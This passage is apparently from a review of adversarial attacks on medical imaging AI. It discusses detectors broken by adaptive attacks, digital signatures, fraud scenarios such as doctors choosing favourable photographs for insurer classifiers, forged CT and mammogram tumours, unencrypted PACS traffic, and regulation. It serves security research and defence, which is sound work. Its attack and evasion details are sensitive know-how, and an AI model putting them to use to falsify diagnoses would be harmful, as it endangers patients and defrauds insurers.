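The attack still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of the retinal images and 90.9% of the X-rays.

An AUC near zero means the detector ranks nearly every altered image as more normal than the genuine ones. The altered images were closer to the average than genuine images are, so a defender could catch them by also flagging images that are unusually close to the average. The attacker could then aim for a typical distance from the average instead of a small one.

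In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences and attacked each using knowledge of how it works. Two, MGM and GMM, are detectors that model the normal range of a network's features, and GMM adds adversarial training. The other three are the ensemble, which averages several networks; the denoiser, which removes noise inside the network; and RBF, which adds layers meant to be harder to manipulate. The table shows classification accuracy with each defence in place. For the detectors, the score takes caught images into account.

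| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| GMM | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM | Retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Ensemble | CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| RBF | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

MGM was set to reject 5% of clean images, so a lenient threshold doesn't explain its failure. The evidence is weaker for the ensemble and RBF, because Levy and colleagues replaced the published network designs with others that worked better on their data. Several of the defences were also poor to begin with. For example, GMM and the denoiser lost about half their accuracy to attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

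Three members of Yao's team had already built a defence against adaptive attacks in *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021). The defence first compresses each image as a JPEG, which removes some fine detail, and then applies a detector trained against attacks on itself. The detector uses features from the network's early layers as well as its deeper ones, because attackers have less control over the early ones. With a budget of 4/256, an attack could raise the average feature value just before the final layer by 481%, but in an early layer by only 7%. Against three kinds of adaptive attack, including one where the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the AUC was at least 98.7%.

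This is the best result against adaptive attacks among these studies, but the same researchers designed the defence and carried out the attacks. The five defences that Levy and colleagues tested had also done better in their inventors' tests. Buğday and colleagues didn't test learned detectors against their MRI attack, because they expect attackers to adapt to any such detector and think publishing one would create false confidence.

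### A detector that adds random noise

A more recent detector, described in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026), adds weak random noise to each image and measures how much the network's prediction changes. The noise hardly affects the prediction for a clean image, but it can disrupt the precise pattern of an adversarial change, so that the prediction moves back towards the correct diagnosis. The detector repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median change exceeds twice the standard deviation measured on clean images.

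Across three network designs and three collections (children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), the method detected 94.8% of altered images on average and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and images that the network misclassified before they were altered. For one network on chest X-rays, the detection rate was 99.1% with these exclusions and 86.1% on all 624 test images. The first exclusion is defensible because missing a failed attack does not harm the patient, but a hospital can't exclude the patients whom its model misdiagnoses.

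In their conclusion, the researchers list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's advantages. They argue that noise destroys information, which makes it hard to create an attack that survives it. But they tried only FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the diagnosis. None of these attacks is designed to evade the detector. The attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which leaves the image just across the boundary between the two diagnoses. A little noise can push such an image back, so these were some of the easiest cases to detect.

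Earlier detectors of this kind have failed against attacks designed for them. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann also used noise and detected 99% of PGD attacks on small photographs, with fewer than 1% false alarms. The reply, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), describes altered images whose predictions respond to noise like those of genuine images, which reduced the detection rate to below 2.2%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports breaking another noise-based detector, which accepted an image only if it was as stable under noise as a genuine one and the network was not unusually confident about it.

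The claim about the 2026 detector is therefore untested, and these precedents make it doubtful. The method might also miss an attack made through image acquisition. If a heavier stain has changed the diagnosis by darkening all the tissue, faint noise won't restore the original colour, so the prediction may not change.

### Ten altered images in ten thousand

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a screening programme processes 10,000 images, of which 10 are altered, and the detector catches 98% of altered images and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones:

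$$10 \times 0.98 = 9.8 \text{ true alerts}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.05 = 499.5 \text{ false alerts}$$

About 10 alerts are correct and 500 are false, so one alert in 51 is for an altered image. The average rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report would give about 9 true alerts and 300 false ones. *Medical Aegis* reports some of its detection rates at a threshold that rejects 10% of normal images, which would produce 1,000 false alerts here.

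Whether a hospital can accept this depends on what happens after an alert. If a radiologist reads every image anyway, staff could ignore the model's answers for flagged images. If the model is meant to replace a first reading, 500 extra readings would use up part of the time it saves.

### False alarms at a new hospital

The 5% in this example applies only to images like those used to set the threshold. A hospital buying a detector of adversarial examples would need to know how often it rejects unaltered images from a site whose images were not used to develop it, but nobody seems to have published that figure. Ma and colleagues, like Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, tested their detectors on unaltered images from the same collections they had used to train the diagnostic networks.

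Indirect evidence suggests that the rate could be high. Researchers also build out-of-distribution detectors to flag images that differ from the training data. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists different centres and acquisition protocols among the causes of the shifts these detectors should find. One experiment in *Know Your Space* (2022) trains detectors on images from all but one of the CAMELYON17 hospitals and scores them on how well they flag images from the remaining one.

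In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detection methods on medical images. In their tissue test, a method succeeds if it separates images made on one scanner from those made on two others. In their brain MRI test, one task is to recognise scans from a type of Siemens scanner that the researchers had withheld from training. They argue that detecting such images can be more useful than trying to make the model handle them, since its predictions on them may be unreliable.

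That makes sense for safety, but if the same methods are used to look for attacks, each success in these tests would be a false alarm. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, was proposed for both purposes.

A simple model shows how quickly false alarms could increase when a detector is used at a new hospital. Suppose the detector's scores for unaltered images follow a bell curve at the original hospital and the same curve, shifted upwards, at the new one. The threshold rejects 5% of unaltered images at the original hospital.

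| AUC for telling the two hospitals apart | Honest images rejected at the new hospital | False alerts per 9,990 honest images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no difference) | 5% | 500 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 5,700 |

Even a slight difference between the hospitals, with an AUC of 0.6, doubles the number of false alarms.

The obvious remedy is to reset the threshold at each hospital using its own images. Statistical detectors make this explicit by comparing a batch of new images with a reference set of clean ones. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, developed such a test for everyday photographs. It compares how widely features are spread in each set and how those features respond to noise, and it limits how often a clean batch triggers an alarm. The limit holds only if the clean batch comes from the same source as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues point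 out that the test checks "distributional equality rather than adversariality", so a harmless change in the images can also trigger an alarm.

A hospital would therefore have to collect its own reference images, make sure that none has been altered, and replace them whenever it changed its scanner or staining recipe. Batch tests are also suited to detecting an attacker who alters many images at once. Zhou and colleagues report results for batches in which between 20% and 100% of the images were altered, but in the screening example, a batch of 100 images would contain 0.1 altered images on average.

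### When an attack looks like another hospital

No threshold lets a detector that receives only pixels block every acquisition-constrained attack while accepting all genuine slides. Suppose an attacker recolours a slide from hospital A to match exactly an image that hospital B could have produced. The detector gives the same result whether the image came from the attacker or from B, so if it accepts all of B's genuine slides, it also accepts the altered one.

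Real imitations are less perfect. A recoloured slide would probably combine B's colours with A's texture, and a detector could look for such mismatches.

A hospital could also compare an image with the origin recorded in its file. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) describes a detector meant to distinguish images taken on one X-ray machine, with various settings, from those taken on other machines. A hospital could use a similar detector to flag a file that is labelled as coming from one machine but contains an image typical of another. This wouldn't catch an attack that stays within the normal settings of the labelled machine, as the ultrasound attack of Byra and colleagues might.

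### Signing the file

Digital signatures avoid the problem of unusual but unaltered images, because checking a signature doesn't involve judging what the image looks like. Levy and colleagues recommend a four-step signing procedure over the defences they broke.

1. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. The result is the signature.
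3. Before diagnosing the image, the software that receives it recomputes the hash and uses the scanner's public key to decrypt the original one.
4. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed since the scanner signed it.

Altering one pixel by one grey level changes an image's hash, so a digital signature would expose the changes of 1/256 that Yao and colleagues hid from feature detectors. Images from a new hospital wouldn't cause false alarms just because they look different. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a field for digital signatures, which some scanners can create.

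Ordinary processing also changes an image's hash, so software that compresses an image, converts it to another format or normalises its stain must first check the old signature and then sign the new file. Outside hospitals may also send unsigned images. The receiving hospital must then either reject legitimate images or accept unsigned ones, which an attacker could exploit.

A valid signature proves only that the key holder signed this exact file. It can't reveal anything that happened before signing. If a laboratory worker leaves a slide in haematoxylin for longer than usual, the scanner signs an accurate image of a darker slide. Nor can a signature reveal that a patient lay at a slightly different angle in an MRI scanner, or that an operator chose a kernel that smooths away a nodule. An attacker who controls the scanner's software can alter the image before the scanner signs it. In MRI,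 signing only the finished image would also miss attacks on the raw measurements, so the scanner would have to sign those as well, and the reconstruction software would have to check the signature.

Provenance records can narrow this gap. They list which machine made the image, with which settings and software, and what happened to the file afterwards. If the signature covers this information, changing the record invalidates the signature. The hospital could then reject any scan whose kernel or ultrasound settings fall outside its normal protocol, even if the pixels look plausible.

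In pathology, many of the steps that affect an image happen before the slide reaches a scanner. A laboratory can log its staining recipe and how long each slide spent in the dye. A signature on that log shows who signed it and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the entries are true.

Levy and colleagues also advise hospitals to encrypt network traffic and keep systems up to date so that attackers can't reach the images. How much this helps depends on how well hospitals protect their image archives in practice.

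### Keeping the model and its data private

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider using private training data and to keep their network's design secret. Levy and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a good defence, because an attacker can often buy the product that contains the model and extract the model from it.

Yao and colleagues tested how well the hiding attack works when the attacker lacks the target's weights. They assumed that the attacker knew the type of network and trained a surrogate on the same images. For one network design, the attack changed the diagnosis of 68.2% of retinal images and 76.4% of X-rays. When the attacker had the weights, the rates were 99.5% and 95.8%, with a perturbation budget only a quarter as large. The attack was also easier to detect in some cases when the attacker lacked the weights. On X-rays, the Mahalanobis detector then had an AUC of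 85.9%, compared with zero when the attacker had the weights. On retinal images, its AUC was only 9.1% even when the attacker lacked them.

Keeping the weights secret made the attack less successful but did not prevent it. The surrogate model was trained on the same images as the target, so keeping the training data private might have weakened the attack further. Secrecy offers less protection if both models start from the same public foundation model, and a dishonest hospital in federated learning receives the weights anyway.

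Keeping the network's design secret does even less to stop a search over acquisition settings, because the search needs only the model's outputs and can take fewer than a hundred queries. Limiting how often someone can submit versions of the same image would hinder it more.

Keeping patients' images private is necessary for other reasons and takes little extra effort. Withholding the model is a harder choice because it would prevent outside researchers from testing it on other hospitals' images or running adaptive attacks like those that exposed weaknesses in the five defences. A developer could instead give independent testers access under contract and keep the weights from everyone else.

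## Reader studies and security analyses: could it be done in a clinic?

Almost all the attackers so far were researchers who owned both the images and the model. In a hospital, an attacker would have to change an image before it reaches the model, without alerting the people who handle it. Because this takes effort, the attacker would also need a reason not to cheat in a simpler way.

### Money and automated decisions

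*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives an early and detailed argument that such attacks are practical. It begins with the financial motive. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. A common practice is upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than it performed. Insurers use software to find unjustified claims and often demand a test result as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses before paying, which would let anyone able to manipulate the algorithm's output influence the payment.

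One of their scenarios concerns dermatologists, whom US insurers pay per procedure. A Florida dermatologist had recently received a 22-year prison sentence after more than 3,000 unnecessary surgical procedures. If an insurer ran every photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for surgery, a dishonest doctor could add noise to the photograph that makes the classifier report melanoma. The doctor could do this only to photographs of moles that are hard to judge, so an expert who reviewed them later couldn't say with confidence that the classifier was wrong.

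A drug company could use the same trick in a trial that relies on a model to measure tumours. An insurer might also use it, adding noise to mildly positive retinal images so that it has to cover fewer operations.

Submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma would be simpler than adding adversarial noise to the patient's own, but an insurer could detect the swap. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each one with the patient's earlier images or search for duplicates. Adversarial noise leaves these identifying details intact, so an altered image of the patient could pass both checks.

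All these scenarios assume that a model's answer triggers a decision without a doctor's independent judgement, so they remain hypothetical wherever a person still decides. Such automation was just becoming possible in April 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its first approval of an image-reading algorithm that makes a diagnosis without a clinician.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) added a less obvious kind of cheating, in which a doctor uses only true billing codes but picks the ones that lead to payment. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

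Images allow similar choices. Rotating a picture to a particular angle can fool a classifier, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues note that a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle. They call this a possible ethical grey zone, whereas adding calculated noise is plainly fraud. The distinction matters for acquisition-constrained attacks in general, because a camera angle, a reconstruction kernel or a heavier stain has an innocent explanation, while nobody adds adversarial noise by accident.

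### Three demonstrations

To show that medical classifiers were vulnerable, Finlayson and colleagues used public images to train one network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, another to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and a third to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three were ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

The researchers attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also optimised a visible patch that pushes a network towards a chosen diagnosis wherever it appears in the image. For comparison, they pasted in patches from the real images that the network had classified most confidently. The table gives each network's accuracy.

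| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| With PGD noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With an optimised patch | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| With a patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Noise prepared on a separately trained network of the same design was weaker but still effective, leaving accuracies between 0.01% and 37.9%.

An attacker could attach the patch to the lens, which would put it in the image before the camera signs the file. However, anyone who looked at the image would see the patch.

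Finlayson and colleagues describe the PGD noise as imperceptible, but this was their own impression, and no doctors read the images. They built the networks themselves, modelling them on published systems. The experiment shows that accurate medical networks can be easy to fool, which later studies have confirmed many times, but it doesn't test the fraud scenarios.

They also list the standardisation of medical imaging as a weakness. Someone attacking a self-driving car has to allow for changing light and viewpoints, while medical images have fixed positions and exposures. Differences between imaging sites weaken this argument when an attacker targets many hospitals, but they matter less when a dishonest dermatologist always uses the same camera in the same room.

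### Why an attacker might not bother

To use pixel noise, an attacker needs the target model or a good surrogate, and must be able to change the file before diagnosis. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes three routes for an attack: manipulating the image data before the model receives it, compromising the software that processes it, and changing it in transit. Someone with that much access might find it easier to alter the written report or the bill, and upcoding doesn't require an image.

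Doctors are another obstacle. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) dismisses adversarial noise as a way to mislead a diagnosis because professionals still look at the images. If noise makes a model report disease in a healthy patient's X-ray, a radiologist will see that the X-ray looks healthy. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument. Both groups gave this argument to explain why they studied forged disease instead, and neither measured how often doctors overrule an incorrect model.

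Whether a doctor catches the model's error probably depends on the direction of the error. A doctor is likely to look at the image before ordering surgery if the model reports cancer in a healthy patient. But if the hospital uses the model to decide which images nobody needs to read, no doctor sees the mistake when it clears a patient who has cancer. A doctor may also accept the model's answer when the image is ambiguous, and Finlayson and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on those images.

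They answer the objection that ordinary fraud is easier by arguing that cheats would adapt, first submitting images of other patients' moles and then turning to adversarial noise once insurers began to check identities. This is plausible, but it means adversarial noise becomes worthwhile only after insurers have blocked easier methods. Choosing a favourable camera angle takes so little effort that a doctor might try it much earlier.

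### What a pathologist noticed

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) showed one pathologist altered images to see whether the diagnosis would change. Their network classified small patches of breast tissue as tumour or not, with 89% accuracy. PGD could flip every classification even when it changed each pixel by only half a grey level, just enough to alter the value after rounding.

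The researchers chose 20 tumour patches that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. The pathologist labelled the originals and the altered versions twice, without knowing the correct answers.

| | Originals labelled as tumour | Altered versions labelled as tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pathologist, first set | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
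| Pathologist, second set | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The noise had no visible effect on the pathologist's accuracy. But every patch contained tumour, so someone who called everything a tumour would have scored 20 out of 20 every time. The totals also don't show whether the pathologist gave both versions of each patch the same label. Even if the labels had matched for all 20 patches, the true share of changed diagnoses could plausibly be as high as 14%.

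Foote and colleagues conclude that trained pathologists can't perceive the changes, which goes beyond what they tested. They asked the pathologists for a label, not whether anything looked odd. A pathologist could notice a strange texture and still recognise the tumour.

### What radiologists noticed

Zhou and colleagues studied whether altered images look real. They used mammograms from 1,284 women and trained generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into healthy breasts and remove it from diseased ones. This is forgery, because it changes the apparent disease. The alterations reversed a diagnostic model's diagnosis for 251 of 363 images that it had classified correctly.

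Five breast-imaging radiologists then marked images as real, not real or unsure. In one session they saw 436 images, half of them forged. They next studied 100 real images beside their forged versions, then judged 440 new images, again half of them forged.

| Experience | Forgeries found, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
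| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

The range of 29 to 71% before training is hard to interpret without the last column. The reader with 13 years' experience found more forgeries after training but recognised only about half of the real images as real. The reader with seven years' experience found the most forgeries in both sessions and still recognised about 95% of the real images. Five readers are too few to tell whether these differences are related to experience.

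Earlier, the readers had also judged 100 images without being told that all were real. Two readers recognised about 90% as real, but the other three recognised 53 to 60%. Some experts doubt a large share of real images once someone raises the possibility of forgery.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the mammograms to roughly half their original width and height, which may have removed useful clues and made real images look strange. The readers also had no patient histories or earlier scans. But unlike radiologists in a busy clinic, they knew to look for forgeries, and half the images in the main sessions were forged. The study therefore doesn't show how often radiologists would detect forgeries in normal work, and it doesn't cover image changes that leave the disease intact.

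### Would a change of stain or scanner look suspicious?

Neither study answers this question. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) warns that attacks may be imperceptible to radiologists. An acquisition-constrained attack, such as a change of stain, can be visible as long as it looks ordinary. A pathologist could see at once that a slide is darker than usual and think nothing of it, because slides often vary that much.

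Whether a slide looks ordinary probably depends on the workplace. In a laboratory with one staining protocol and one scanner, a slide with another hospital's colours would stand out. A pathologist who receives slides from twenty hospitals would have less reason to question it. So would a company whose software analyses images from many customers, and its staff may never look at the images.

Some evidence suggests that experts notice inconsistencies within one image. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) pasted tumours from other patients into ten CT scans and mixed these with ten scans of genuine cancer. A radiologist identified all ten pasted tumours but also called three genuine scans fake. The signs included severed airways and patches of noise that didn't match their surroundings, since CT noise forms local patterns. A scan that looked throughout as though it came from another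 machine wouldn't have such a mismatch, though a stain change that recoloured only the nuclei might produce one.

Researchers could test this with a design from *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. In that study, ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, but each exam was blurred by a different amount for each radiologist. This shows how blur changes readings without anyone reading the same exam more than once. Similarly, ten pathologists could read the same slides, with each slide shown in a different hospital's stain colours to each pathologist. They would give a diagnosis first and then say whether anything about the slide had made them want to check its origin, because asking about authenticity at the start could provoke the kind of doubt seen in the mammogram study.

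### Forging the disease

Forgery is a more direct way to mislead a hospital, and the evidence that it fools doctors is stronger. Mirsky and colleagues built a system that cuts a small cube out of a lung scan and uses a generative network to fill the gap with either a tumour or healthy tissue. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them.

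They reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour, and found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans whose tumours the system had removed. (The paper's summaries give higher success rates for removal, between 94% and 95.8%, but the counts here come from its results for individual patients.) A prize-winning lung cancer model reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

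The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, ten of which had been altered. The attack still succeeded in 70% of cases for added tumours and 90% for removed ones according to the results section, or 60% and 87% according to the introduction. Both pairs of figures are imprecise because there were only five scans of each kind, but knowing about the attack clearly wasn't enough to stop it.

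*Jekyll* produced similar results with less specialised readers. Its generative network redraws a chest X-ray so that the heart looks enlarged while the ribs and other identifying features stay the same. Three resident physicians with chest X-ray experience judged 50 forgeries mixed with 100 real images. At least two of the three saw an enlarged heart in 80% of the forgeries, compared with 88% of the real X-rays from patients with the condition.

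When asked to tell real images from forged ones, the residents were right 48%, 48% and 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. Mangaokar and colleagues had selected forgeries that a disease classifier gave a probability above 0.8, so a random sample might have been less convincing. Radiologists might also have done better than residents.

Forging a scan works better than adding adversarial noise for someone who wants to harm a patient or frighten a politician into resigning, two of the motives that Mirsky and colleagues list. A forger doesn't need to know which model the hospital uses, or whether it uses one. Adversarial noise would also leave a tumour visible to any doctor who looked at the scan.

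The comparison can come out differently for someone who wants a payment or a favourable trial result. A second scan or a biopsy could expose a forged tumour. But an auditor who checks a mole that a doctor photographed from a favourable angle will find the right patient, the right mole and an unedited photograph. Only the model's answer is wrong, and that could pass for an ordinary mistake.

### Where an image can change

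An attacker's options depend on where in the process they work. The stages below are general, and in a small clinic one person may control several of them.

| Stage | Who controls it | What can change | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Laboratory staff | Stain strength and colour | How the stain shifts the model's answers |
| Acquisition | Operators and service engineers | Angle, settings, reconstruction | The same, or the model's answer to each attempt |
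| Storage and transfer | The hospital's IT staff and suppliers | Any pixel | For noise, the model or a surrogate; for forgery, neither |
| Upload to a vendor or insurer | The sending clinic, then the recipient | Any pixel, or which image to send | As above |

A laboratory worker has legitimate access to the tissue but little control over the result. Staining happens before the image exists, so the worker can't calculate the best change for a particular slide, and each new attempt requires staining another slice of tissue. The worker could more easily alter the staining of a whole batch, but that would be sabotage and wouldn't let them choose one patient's diagnosis.

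An operator can often repeat an image easily. The automated ultrasound attack by Byra and colleagues needed about sixty queries, but a person who sees the model's answer could try a few settings and keep the most useful image, without hacking or any knowledge of machine learning.

Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole if the model's score exceeds 0.5. A certain mole scores 0.46 on average, and differences in angle and lighting make the score vary from one photograph to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single photograph then passes with a probability of 21%. If the doctor takes five and submits the one with the highest score, the probability is

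$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^5 \approx 0.69$$

A mole that averages 0.3 would pass only about once in 6,000 such attempts. The numbers are invented, but they show why this kind of selection works best on borderline patients. The doctor also needs to see the scores, so an insurer could make the selection harder by hiding them and accepting only the first photograph taken.

Outsiders would more likely target the systems that store and transfer scans. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which also delivers them to doctors' screens. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 842 PACS servers and 1,849 other medical image servers reachable from the internet. With one hospital's permission, they also intercepted a CT scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner and could read its contents.

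The supplier of that hospital's PACS, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice. The researchers also hadn't seen any PACS use the digital signatures that the file format allows. These findings show that the access an attacker needs was realistic at the time, but they are seven years old and the interception test covered one hospital, so they don't establish how exposed hospitals are now.

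Insiders are a concern too. A report that Mirsky and colleagues cite attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to them. In the fraud scenarios, the insider owns the image, so an insurer can't rely on a clinic's security to stop the clinic itself from altering a file. A signature made by the camera would expose edited pixels, but it wouldn't show that the doctor had chosen the image from five photographs.

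To imitate a particular hospital, an attacker also needs to know which hospitals the model learned from and which diagnosis it associates with each. Someone who works at a hospital knows its stains and scanners well but may know nothing about the vendor's training data. Developers who publish their data sources make this easier to learn, but they also help hospitals judge whether a model suits their images.

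### Reported attacks

Attacks on hospital computers are common. Mirsky and colleagues describe many from 2018 that exposed data and interrupted care. These attacks differ from secretly altering an image to change a model's diagnosis.

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of them worked, said more generally that adversarial examples had not yet had much effect outside research. Later warnings don't show whether this has changed. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that radiological images are increasingly a target of cyberattacks, including adversarial attacks on diagnostic models, but give no example with the statement. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* discusses malicious manipulation as a possibility.

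A lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary error. The mammogram model in Zhou and colleagues' study missed 30 of 74 cancers without any attack. If an attack had made it miss two more, the hospital would have had no reason to suspect anything. To find out, the hospital would need the original image, or a record of the settings and any repeated scans.

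The fraud scenarios also require an insurer, regulator or hospital to act on a model's answer without an independent reading. Investigators could check this condition more easily than the others. A survey of where this already happens would be more informative about the current risk than another demonstration that a network can be fooled.

### What regulators ask for

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for monitoring and fixing security vulnerabilities, along with a list of each device's software components. The FDA also issues guidance, which is not legally binding. Its guidance on device cybersecurity recommends that manufacturers analyse likely threats and test their defences. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, the use of inputs crafted to make a model err, among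 the threats to consider.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is more explicit. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and control. These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices.

Article 15 treats accidental and deliberate failures separately. One paragraph requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in a system's surroundings, which seem to include an unfamiliar scanner. Another requires resilience to unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities. A doctor who picks a favourable angle or an approved setting is authorised to use the equipment, so arguably neither paragraph covers this behaviour.

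The article also doesn't prescribe a particular attack for testing, so a manufacturer could show that its model withstands small pixel changes without trying a different stain or reconstruction kernel. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* argues that tests based only on conventional gradient attacks may miss clinically relevant weaknesses, and recommends adding generative and clinically constrained attacks. In pathology, one such attack would be a search over real laboratories' stains.

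Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues thought that regulating too early could lock in an inaccurate idea of the threat. They also thought that holding back every vulnerable algorithm might do more harm than good, since these algorithms could improve care for millions of people. They preferred gradual measures, such as extending existing rules for hospital laboratories. Those rules could cover staining and scanning records as well as image files, while a requirement limited to pixel noise would leave out the records.
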